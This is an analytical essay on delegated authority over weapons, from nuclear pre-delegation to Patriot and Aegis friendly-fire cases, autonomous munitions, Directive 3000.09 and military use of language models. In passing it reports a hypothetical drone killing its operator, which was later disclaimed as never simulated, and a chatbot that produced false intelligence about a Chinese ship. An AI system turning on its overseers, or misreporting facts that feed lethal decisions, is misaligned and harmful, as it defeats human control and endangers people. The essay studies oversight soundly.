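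Glaeser's theory is less useful for predicting what a particular unit will do. Fear and exhaustion affected both the generals at El Chico, who fired, and the officers of B-59, who did not. He says frontline troops can steady a crisis if they keep the broader strategy in mind, but he offers no way to tell beforehand which troops will. He concedes that judgment is sometimes better at the top and sometimes lower down, and that nobody can know in advance which. The theory also doesn't explain Maultsby's flight, which went wrong without anyone reinterpreting an order.

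### Always and never

Orders issued in advance can fail in many ways, but leaders with nuclear weapons find it difficult to issue only a few. The political scientist Peter Feaver explains that these leaders want the weapons always to be available when they order their use, even after a surprise attack, and never to go off otherwise. Many measures that help with one of these aims make the other harder. In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017), Feaver and Geers add a third demand, that civilians control nuclear weapons far more tightly than conventional ones.

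Pre-delegation favours "always". Feaver and Geers think it makes sense where an enemy could kill the president or cut his communications, because the alternatives are worse. Legal succession might take too long, and could put a cabinet officer who knew little about the war plans in charge of a nuclear war. If command passed automatically to the next most senior survivor, several people might each believe they were in charge as communications failed and recovered. An advance instruction costs almost nothing and leaves legal authority with the president, who can make it as narrow as he likes and take back control once he is in contact.

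But the commander who holds such authority must have everything he needs to give a valid order, since a lock that required a code from Washington would defeat the purpose. His subordinates then can't tell a proper order from an improper one. The system relies on his integrity and on his interpreting the conditions as the president would. General Curtis LeMay, Power's predecessor at the Strategic Air Command, told a presidential commission in 1957 that if he saw the Russians massing aircraft for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off.

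Feaver and Geers find the case for pre-delegation much stronger for defensive weapons, such as nuclear-tipped air-defence missiles. These are useful only for a very short time, and they would explode mainly over the United States and Canada, which would put less pressure on the enemy to escalate. American presidents extended pre-delegation beyond defensive weapons. Under a plan called Furtherance, if the president was dead or missing, the instructions could require a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China. In October 1968, President Johnson's advisers recommended letting commanders respond against only one of the two, and responding to a conventional attack without nuclear weapons. Moscow and Beijing were bitter rivals by then, and under the old instructions officers might have destroyed China because of something the Soviet Union had done.

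Those officers would have been acting with full authority. The idea of "always" and "never" distinguishes authorised from unauthorised use, but it does not account for actions that a leader may have authorised and would no longer want. Feaver and Geers warn of a related problem, that leaders and officers can come to understand the same doctrine differently. But even if both understand it perfectly, the situation may have changed since the leader approved it.

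### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. A leader must decide in advance whether a commander who receives an alarm may fire at once or must ask for approval. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is real, *d* the chance that approval comes too late, *L* the loss if a real attack goes unanswered, and *F* the loss from firing in error.

If the commander must ask before firing, the attack may be real and the answer may come too late, so the expected loss is p·d·L. If he may fire at once, he may fire on a false alarm, so the expected loss is (1 − p)·F. Delegation is better when p·d·L is greater than (1 − p)·F.

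| | When the leader issues the rule | After negotiations begin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the alarm is real (p) | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Chance that approval comes too late (d) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Loss if a real attack goes unanswered (L) | 10 | 10 |
| Loss from firing in error (F) | 20 | 100 |
| Expected loss if the commander must ask | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Expected loss if he may fire at once | 2 | 70 |

The leader is right at first to delegate the decision to fire. Then the other side offers to negotiate. An attack becomes less likely, so any alarm is more likely to be false, and a mistaken shot could wreck a settlement. Delegation is now a very bad choice, but the rule still requires the commander to fire. He may not know about the talks, and his orders give him no way to tell that the reasons for giving them no longer apply.

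Either change alone would have reversed the answer. With F at 20, delegation is better only if p is above 0.8. With F at 100, p must be above about 0.95. Worse communications would not justify delegation after negotiations begin, because even if approval always came too late, the expected loss would be 3 from waiting and 70 from delegating. But if L, the loss from an unanswered attack, were 1,000 instead of 10, waiting would have an expected loss of 150, and delegation would still be better at 70. A president who feared losing the power to retaliate could therefore reasonably keep a dangerous instruction in force during negotiations.

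The model leaves out a great deal. Its commander fires at every alarm, whereas in 1962 some officers hesitated and looked for more evidence. Its leader always decides correctly if the question reaches him in time. The model counts no loss from a justified shot, and its enemy does not react to the delegation, although knowing about it might deter him or make him strike sooner. It puts very different losses on a single scale. Nobody in 1962 could have given a reliable figure for p, so a leader might not notice when the better choice had changed.

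### From nuclear to cyber weapons

Feaver and Geers apply the argument to attacks on computer networks, where they see three of the same pressures. Malicious code travels faster than any missile. The most advanced attacks exploit flaws that only the attacker knows about, so they are likely to surprise defenders. The technology is so specialised that few political leaders understand it well. Guidance written calmly before a crisis may therefore help leaders get "what they want and not merely what they ask for".

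That seems optimistic, because Feaver and Geers themselves expect surprise to make precise conditions hard to write. They think cyber commanders might therefore need looser instructions than nuclear commanders had, which would leave operators to guess more about what the leader wants. They also warn that rules issued today may not be valid tomorrow because the technology changes so quickly.

They are cautious about copying the nuclear practice for two reasons. The origin of a ballistic missile is clear, but a hacker can work through other people's computers, and shutting one down might disrupt a hospital. Cyberattacks are also much less destructive than nuclear ones, and victims can sometimes reverse the damage quickly. In the terms of the worked example, the case for delegation is weaker because L is smaller and uncertainty about the attacker makes an error more likely.

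Feaver and Geers would therefore give advance authority mainly for defence. An operator can block malicious traffic without knowing who sent it, and many system administrators already have the power to do so. Feaver and Geers would require a firm identification of the attacker before any significant retaliation. But they would allow a limited counterstrike against the attacking computer if there is no time to consult anyone and no other way to prevent grave harm.

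Feaver and Geers doubt that even a commander with advance authority could respond in time to the fastest attacks, because the damage may be done before he has collected any evidence. The authority to respond would then have to go to an automated system. They consider some automation inevitable in defending networks, and think leaders should find it easy to approve as long as the system's actions are purely defensive.

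## What standing instructions do military AI systems run on?

Warships and bases have had automatic defences for decades, because an incoming missile may leave a crew only seconds to react. People still have to decide beforehand what such a system may fire at, and they do so through a *standing instruction*, the machine's counterpart of a standing order. A standing instruction consists of the settings, engagement rules or written text that people give an AI system before it acts. These instructions range from a few numbers on a console, the most rigid kind, to paragraphs of ordinary English, the most open. They also differ in who can change them once an operation has begun, and in what happens when the machine loses contact with its operators.

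### From numbers to sentences

On ships with Aegis, the American navy's main air-defence system, the crew enter conditions such as a target's speed, height and distance. They also choose whether the system may fire on its own at anything that meets the conditions or must wait for a person's approval. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun for close defence, can find, track and shoot at an incoming missile without human help. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, cited both systems as evidence that the Pentagon had used autonomy for decades (DefenseScoop, 2023).

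The captain is responsible for these settings, and the crew can change them or turn off the automatic mode at any moment. The operators are on the same ship as the weapon, so they can still control it if they lose touch with headquarters. But the settings are a list of speeds and heights, and they don't include what the government is trying to achieve that day. A captain who learns that negotiations have begun has to remember the settings and change them himself.

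*Weapons control statuses* are instructions to air-defence crews about when they may fire. Under "weapons hold", a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at targets they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons free", at anything they have not identified as friendly, which includes unidentified aircraft. Moscow gave Pliyev's anti-aircraft batteries a rule close to "weapons hold", forbidding them to fire at American aircraft that were not attacking.

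In American practice, the commander in charge of an area's air defence sets the status and may delegate the power to change it. Commanders further down may tighten it for their own units but not loosen it. A battery that loses contact generally continues under the last status it received and the standing rules of engagement, so a "weapons free" status set in the first hour of a war can still apply after the reason for it has gone. The crew must also turn the status into settings on the machine. Somebody has to decide what counts as identification, and the machine applies that decision to every aircraft on the screen.

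Drones and loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target, operate within set limits on place, time and target type. A planner might enter a ten-kilometre square, forty minutes and the radar signal of a certain kind of missile battery. Analysts and engineers compile the library of signals or images long beforehand, so the officer who launches the weapon relies on their idea of what a target looks like. If the communications link is working, an operator can often redirect the weapon or call it off.

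A system that loses its link falls back on its *lost-link default*, the behaviour that designers or operators have set for a loss of contact, if it has one. Large remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Reaper typically fly a preplanned route home or circle until the link returns. Cheaper drones often have no useful default. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, most of today's uncrewed systems fall out of the sky or drift off course when jamming cuts the link. A munition that picks its own targets can continue its mission without a link, which makes it attractive to an army whose signals the enemy is jamming. Once the link is lost, only the limits set before launch restrain it.

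It is hard to tell how common such weapons are. CSIS says that nobody has fielded a drone with complete autonomy, from planning its route to choosing how to strike, and that Russia's V2U comes closest. Later in the same paper, it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. "Autonomous" evidently covers several levels of independence even within one paper.

A *language-model agent* is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions. It takes its instructions in words. The company that develops the model trains it to accept some requests and refuse others. A contractor or military office then writes standing instructions for a particular job, and an officer or analyst adds the task. The standing instructions might tell the agent to list vehicles that threaten a convoy and rank them by urgency. The agent can produce a list without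 a definition of "threaten", so the instruction covers situations its writer never imagined, but the writer also can't be sure what it covers.

Whoever controls the standing instructions can change them within seconds for every user at once. The developer can also change the underlying model, and the same instructions may then produce different results. If the connection fails, an agent whose model runs on a distant server stops, but one whose model runs on a computer at the front can keep following its last instructions and will get no notice if someone withdraws them.

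American forces already use language models in planning and intelligence. *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a June 2026 report by the Washington news outlet NOTUS, describes Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT as helping troops analyse data and identify likely targets. Claude reportedly helped organise 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of the American campaign against Iran, an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people may have shared the work of approving them. Without Claude's instructions, outsiders cannot judge how much of the choice was left to the model.

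### Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The January 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, defines an *autonomous weapon system* as one that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. In a *semi-autonomous* system, the operator selects the individual targets or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. A missile that an operator sends after four tanks on a road is semi-autonomous. A model of tank doesn't count as a specific group, so a missile that searches a valley for any tank of one model is autonomous.

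The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over a weapon's use. It does not define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, by choosing the area, the time and the kind of target. This is reasonable for a missile defence that has to react in seconds, but the commander may have made those choices hours before the weapon fires.

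A Defense Department official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's text does not support this, since it sets out how officials can approve weapons that choose their own targets. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy. The official may have been describing current practice, which a commander could change without breaking the directive.

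The rule closest to the problem of 1962 covers weapons that cannot keep to their instructions. Testing must give sufficient confidence that a system will complete engagements within time, area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions". A system that cannot do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

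This safeguard helps when a weapon strays or runs late, but much less when the intentions themselves change. Suppose a commander launches a munition with forty minutes to search a ten-kilometre square, and the two governments agree on a ceasefire after twenty. If jamming has cut the link, the munition is still in the right place at the right time, and nothing it can measure would make it stop or request instructions. The air force's sampling flights in October 1962 would have passed the same test when they took off, because their route and hour matched the schedule.

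The directive's definition of failure also leaves out the political leader. It defines an "unintended engagement" as one against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend" to be targets. By that definition, the shooting down of Major Anderson's U-2 was intended, because General Grechko knew what he was firing at. A separate clause does require everyone who uses these weapons to follow the rules of engagement, which Grechko broke. The directive therefore covers weapons that depart from their commander's intent and commanders who disobey orders, but it does much less to address cases where the weapon and the commander both follow rules that the president no longer wants.

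The original directive was more explicit about lost communications than the current one. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that a weapon that lost contact would not start choosing targets that no authorised person had selected. The 2023 version has no such sentence, although it lists "communications degradation" among the causes of failure. It exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they are not designed to operate autonomously in any mode. A drone designed to pick its own targets when jammed would therefore need approval, but the directive does not forbid it.

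Three senior officials must all give that approval before formal development and again before the military puts the weapon into use. The undersecretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs take part both times. The officials must review a weapon again if its algorithms, missions, operating environment or targets change substantially. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

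Several kinds of weapon do not need the review. One exemption covers systems that defend bases and crewed ships against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are equipment rather than people. The directive does not apply to mines or autonomous cyber capabilities, so it does not cover the automated network defences that Feaver and Geers expected. Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out that it also does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones extensively.

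Before a weapon enters service, the reviewers must also confirm that somebody is monitoring changes in its environment, data and use that could make it fail. They must see evidence that engineers can reprogram it quickly. These provisions come closest to a duty to revisit old instructions, but they address faults in the weapon's behaviour. A munition that works correctly under an obsolete policy would not obviously trigger them.

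### The revision of 2026 and the quarrel over definitions

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. The latest official public version is still from January 2023, but the order also called for a classified annex, so some new guidance may be secret.

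A yearly review is sensible because the directive is itself a standing order and can go out of date. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on this technology may be obsolete within six months. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat, worried more about haste, and asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up deployment, shortened testing or reduced the scope for human judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 revision, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that the text could already accommodate new technology and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He was partly defending his own work, but he also thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

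The dispute over definitions concerns software that helps choose targets but carries no explosives. The directive treats finding, prioritising and suggesting targets as semi-autonomous functions as long as an operator makes the decision, and it excludes systems that are not weapons. Planning software can therefore draw up a target list without review by the senior officials, even if the person who approves the list has little time to check it.

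CSIS proposes to define an autonomous weapon system as any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is in a munition or in software that directs forces. This would change the present definition only modestly, since such software arguably meets it already. But the same paper also includes any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which is a far wider test. It would cover software whose every suggestion a human approves, and perhaps a program that decides which unit gets ammunition first. If officials had to review all of it, they would have little time for the dangerous cases.

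*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for a smaller update. Tan says there is no agreed definition of "autonomous weapons", a gap that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed. The House Armed Services Committee has moved partway towards CSIS's position. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, the committee's 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called a "big change".

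There is a good case for covering planning software in some form. NOTUS reports that early in the Iran war American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military facility. The account does not show that a language model chose the school. But an outdated database entry can cause a strike on the wrong place even if the weapon and its operator do as they should, and a review of the weapon alone would not find that error.

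The Senate's version of the bill (U.S. Senate, 2026) would bar the military from letting AI decide whether to use a nuclear weapon, and from planning attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase it leaves as vague as the directive does. It would also require personnel to "consistently monitor" deployed autonomous weapons that use AI, which could turn out to be the stricter requirement. Nobody can monitor a munition that has lost its communications link, so a literal reading would rule out the weapons that armies want for use under jamming.

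### How far deployment has gone

The June memorandum mainly directs the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. They must remove "unnecessary barriers" to AI, give their staff the most advanced commercial models without delay, and revise procurement within 120 days. The memorandum also requires that AI systems be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed. If the agencies apply that definition strictly, it will be hard to reconcile with weapons that operate out of contact.

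Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), a four-star officer will lead the command, which is meant to speed up adoption of autonomous and robotic systems across all the services. Hegseth wants to put decisions and money closer to frontline units so they can adapt quickly, as Ukraine's forces have done.

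The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet, but a team called Project Agincourt is preparing it. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports the timetable set in a memo of 30 November. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs legislation, but the memo adds that if Congress does not act, Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

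These plans mostly cover buying, building and fielding uncrewed systems. Vincent's reports do not mention who will write the systems' engagement limits or who may change them during an operation. Frontline control could help, because people near the fighting will notice first if a target library is wrong, but they will probably be the last to hear that the government's aims have changed, as Grechko was.

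The written policy may also be a poor guide to what the programmes do. A congressional watchdog found in October that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Some of the projects it surveyed involved target recognition.

### Whose instructions count?

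In 1962 each side's chain of command officially ended with one political leader. A language model in a military system takes instructions from several sources. The developer's training and terms of use come first, then the standing instructions from whoever built the system, then the commander's rules and the user's task. The government sets policy for the builder, the commander and the user, but it discovered in 2026 that it does not set policy for the developer.

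Early that year the Pentagon decided that vendors must accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that such weapons might prove critical to national defence but objected that today's most advanced models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them.

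The Pentagon rejected these limits on 27 February. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* calls the Pentagon's actions against the company in February and March coercive and unprecedented. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) calls the decision a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. The immediate military stakes were smaller than the dispute suggests, because the Congressional Research Service found no public sign that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon.

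Anthropic refused the two uses for different reasons. Its limit on surveillance reflects a view about what a government should do to its citizens, and an elected government can fairly reply that Congress and the courts should settle that question. Amodei explained its limit on weapons as a technical judgment that could change as models improve. The government agrees in principle that weapons must be reliable, and Directive 3000.09 requires extensive testing to show that they are, so the two sides disagreed mainly about who decides when a model is ready for use in weapons. The developer better understands how the model fails, but the military knows more about the mission and will be accountable for the result.

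The June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy without naming Anthropic. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on, prevent its use, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they may grant exceptions of up to a year. It is unclear whether Anthropic and the Pentagon have since reached an agreement.

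The government has good reason to want this, because a commander cannot make plans that depend on a system that a company's executives might switch off during a battle. CSIS goes further and argues that the military should own the software that directs its drones, so that no chief executive's decision can affect it. The memorandum defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals" with properly designated authority, which excludes vendors.

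A check outside the commander's control can also prevent a disaster, as the separate custody of the nuclear warheads in Cuba might have done. But the troops who held those warheads ultimately answered to Khrushchev. Anthropic's executives do not answer to the president in that way, so the comparison supports independent checks on commanders more than it supports letting a company provide them.

Contracts cannot remove the developer's influence entirely. Training shapes what a model refuses and how it interprets a vague order, and officers cannot withdraw these tendencies as they would an order. The memorandum is unclear on whether a trained refusal counts as a company's power to "prevent use". Its ban on unapproved changes also means that a developer who finds a dangerous fault must wait for permission to correct it.

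Even if the president were the only principal, the practical problem that Kennedy had with his separate headquarters would remain. If the president changed course during an operation, people would have to find every engagement setting, target library and written prompt that reflected the old policy and change them all in time. Neither the directive nor the June memorandum assigns anyone that job.

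## Have automated weapons already acted against their operators' intent?

The best-documented case of an automated weapon acting against its users' intent comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. American crews using Patriot, an air-defence missile system, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies them, largely by how they fly. The classification criteria are a rigid standing instruction, because engineers program them long before anyone knows which war the system will be used in.

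### The Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. As it began to descend, a Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw a new symbol on their screen, indicating an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. It seemed to be coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, and got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, and the missile killed both men in the Tornado.

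According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the battery's crew had complied with their rules of engagement. Those rules let them defend the battery against an anti-radiation missile, much as Moscow's rules let its batteries in Cuba fire at attacking aircraft. General Grechko had to judge for himself whether an attack had begun, but in Kuwait the symbol on the screen largely determined the answer before the crew could think about it.

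The symbol was wrong because the criteria behind it were very broad. The programmers had written them to cover the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land also met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and reflected what Iraq was known to have. Broad criteria make some sense for a battery that could be sent anywhere, but somebody needed to revise them once the army knew where this one was going.

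Several other safeguards failed that night. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning, so the airmen did not know to follow the procedures for a failed IFF. All coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted code, but nobody had loaded it into the battery's equipment. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring unit's radio. The inquiry called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the crew lacked full links to headquarters, not that the machine was choosing targets by itself.

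If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but the same delay might have killed them if the target had been a real missile.

American and British officials stressed different causes. US Central Command, which ran the war, said that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and traced the mistake to the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) system, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). In a statement to Parliament, the British defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) also blamed the wide classification criteria and the rules of engagement. Caplin's explanation is more convincing because equipment breaks in every war, and a safe rule has to allow for friendly aircraft that don't return an IFF signal.

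### Why the crews believed the screen

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's design was a poor match for the war. Its operating procedure was largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software, which would have suited a heavy missile attack. But in thirty days, Patriot crews engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or by the board's count 4,000 friendly flights per enemy missile.

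At that ratio, even a very accurate classifier produces many false alarms. If it recognised every enemy missile and mislabelled only one friendly flight in 4,000, every 4,000 flights would produce one true alarm and, on average, one false one. An operator who saw an alarm would have only an even chance of facing a real missile. Patriot's true error rate is not public, but the crews had learned to act as if an alarm were almost certainly right. They had even less reason to trust an alarm for an anti-radiation missile, because none of the nine real missiles that American Patriot units engaged was of that type.

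The army had some warning that Patriot could misclassify aircraft. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that a series of operational tests had revealed the fault, but developers did not fully fix it and operators' training never covered it. Crews practised fixed drills, and the army often put inexperienced people in key positions. According to an army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had also concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air.

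Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the study, worried about the operators' "lack of vigilance" and their absolute trust in automation. Hawley agreed that they trusted it too much but warned against blaming them too heavily, since they had done what their training and the culture of their branch encouraged. In his account, Patriot had gradually changed over 25 years from a weapon that people operated into one that they mostly supervised, and the army had not changed its procedures and training to match.

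The Kuwait case differs from Captain Maultsby's flight in 1962, when a routine continued after the president's aims had changed. Coalition commanders never wanted to shoot down their own aircraft, and the settings would have been just as wrong on the first day of the war. The instruction failed because its writers had prepared for different conditions in the air.

### The F/A-18

On 2 April 2003, Patriot missiles killed Lieutenant Nathan White, an American navy pilot flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. The Washington Post (2004) reported Central Command's finding that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken his aircraft for an Iraqi missile.

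Having three groups of people was probably a weaker safeguard than it seemed because, as Sagan argued about nuclear forces, backups help much less if they are not independent. The Patriot units used the same kind of equipment and had much the same training, so a second opinion was likely to contain the same mistake as the first.

It is less clear here than in the Tornado case whether the crews followed their rules. *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, a news report on the investigation, says soldiers violated standard launch procedures, but that the published summary gave no details. FlightGlobal's *Surface-to-air missile system investigated following 2 April loss of US Navy Hornet* notes that a battery needed its tactical control officer's permission before engaging. If the soldiers broke a rule that would have saved White, his death was partly due to disobedience, like the shooting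 down of Major Anderson's U-2.

Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on the original Directive 3000.09, gives a more troubling account in his book *Army of None* (2018). He writes that the radar was showing a false missile track and an officer ordered the launchers to be ready but did not order them to fire. Patriot was in its automatic mode, so making the launchers ready was enough to start the attack. If he is right, this is the closest known case to a machine firing before its operators had decided to. The official summary described a mistake by the operators, and settling the matter would require the full investigation.

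In a third incident, a radar locked onto an American F-16 south of Najaf, and the pilot fired a radar-seeking missile at the source, a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*, one analyst expected the Pentagon to look closely at whether the battery's automated mode had locked on without an operator. The pilot could not tell whether a person had chosen to aim at the F-16.

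### The Vincennes

The best-known earlier disaster involving an automated air-defence system had almost the opposite cause. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian identification (IFF) code, but sailors in the control room reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. Captain Will Rogers had only a few minutes to decide, and he authorised the missile launch when the aircraft did not answer radio warnings.

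The navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked as designed. It concluded that the crew, under stress, had interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected. The captain of the USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate, had followed the same aircraft and judged it no threat.

The equipment contributed to the confusion. An operator had left the IFF query pointed at the airport, so the *Vincennes* picked up a military code, probably from another aircraft on the ground there. Some later analysts also think that Aegis had given the airliner a new track number, so that when Rogers asked about the old one, he heard the altitude of a different aircraft that really was descending. But the correct information was available throughout, and a person made the decision to fire.

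Telling operators to trust their computer more, or less, is not much help unless they can find out when it is likely to be wrong. More trust would have helped the *Vincennes* crew but not the Patriot crew in Kuwait, who trusted their system too much. The army's tests might have shown the Patriot crews when to doubt the system, but the crews never received the results.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

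In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report contained a false claim that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported this for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst at Special Operations Command had asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.

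The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military. The familiar format apparently made it look like any other report, and people who receive such reports tend to assume that somebody has checked them. American forces prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were getting ready to board when officials rechecked the underlying intelligence, found the error and called off the operation.

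The chatbot supplied a false input and people made every decision that followed, so no machine was carrying out a standing instruction. The orders also didn't obviously depart from what the government wanted, since it might well have wanted to stop a ship that really was carrying such a cargo. The commanders were in roughly the opposite position to the crew of the *Vincennes*, who had good data and misread it.

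The evidence comes from four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that Central Command had not immediately responded to questions, and that CNN did not specify what the ship was actually carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which may be an exaggeration, since China could have responded to a boarding in many ways short of war. But the sources' account of the near-boarding is detailed and plausible.

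A second look at the evidence, while there was still time to stop, saved the situation. Kennedy gave his officials a similar chance to recheck the evidence on 24 October 1962, when he told the navy not to board any Soviet ships for at least an hour. In 2026 the military could not count on such a check. Schuler cites CNN's finding that different parts of the military use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying the systems' output.

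### Other cases since 2022

Outdated data reportedly led to the strike on an Iranian girls' school early in the same war. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign who attribute more than 150 deaths to human error. Military Times reported that people who had asked whether a person verified the target were still waiting for an official explanation. Unless further evidence appears, this is not a case of a machine choosing a target against its operators' wishes.

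Two recent friendly-fire incidents look more like those of 2003. In one, in December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg*, which also has Aegis, shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected safely. Fabey, in *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*, reported that Central Command had acknowledged the mistake, but its initial statement did not establish what part, if any, automation had played.

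The second took place in Kuwait. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* described a general consensus that a Kuwaiti Patriot had fired, although anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that it was a Kuwaiti F/A-18. The incident bears on automated weapons mainly if a Patriot fired, in which case the important question is whether its software had again mislabelled a friendly aircraft.

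Public evidence about drones and loitering munitions is limited, and the best-known examples establish very little. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a data link, against retreating troops in 2020. The panel did not show that the drone had chosen its own targets. Even if the drone had, its operators presumably wanted to hit those troops.

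In 2023 Tucker Hamilton, an American air force colonel, described a thought experiment in which a simulated drone killed its operator for interfering with its mission. The story spread around the world as an account of a real simulation before he explained that the air force had never run one.

A real incident can be just as hard to interpret. About twenty Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025. Polish leaders called the incursion deliberate, while Belarus said that jamming had sent drones off course. From the ground, a drone sent across the border deliberately looks the same as one that has gone off course. If a munition selects its own targets, investigators would also need to know what limits its operators had set, what its sensors detected and whether its link to the operators was working. The impact usually destroys the munition, and armies at war have little reason to publish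 the other evidence.

### How often does it happen?

Even for Patriot in 2003, the failure rate depends on what it is measured against. Two of the eleven engagements by American units hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Hawley reports that this figure prompted the army to commission his study. Dividing the same two losses by the 41,000 coalition sorties gives a rate of about one in 20,000. The Defense Science Board noted that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so the rate per observation would be lower still.

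All three figures are legitimate, but they measure different things. A pilot wants to know the risk of each flight. An officer deciding whether to let a battery fire on the computer's recommendation needs to know how often its recommendations to attack are wrong, and 18 per cent is much closer to that rate. But that figure is based on only eleven engagements. If they were independent trials, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 2 to 52 per cent. They were not independent, since the crews shared software and training, so the real uncertainty is greater.

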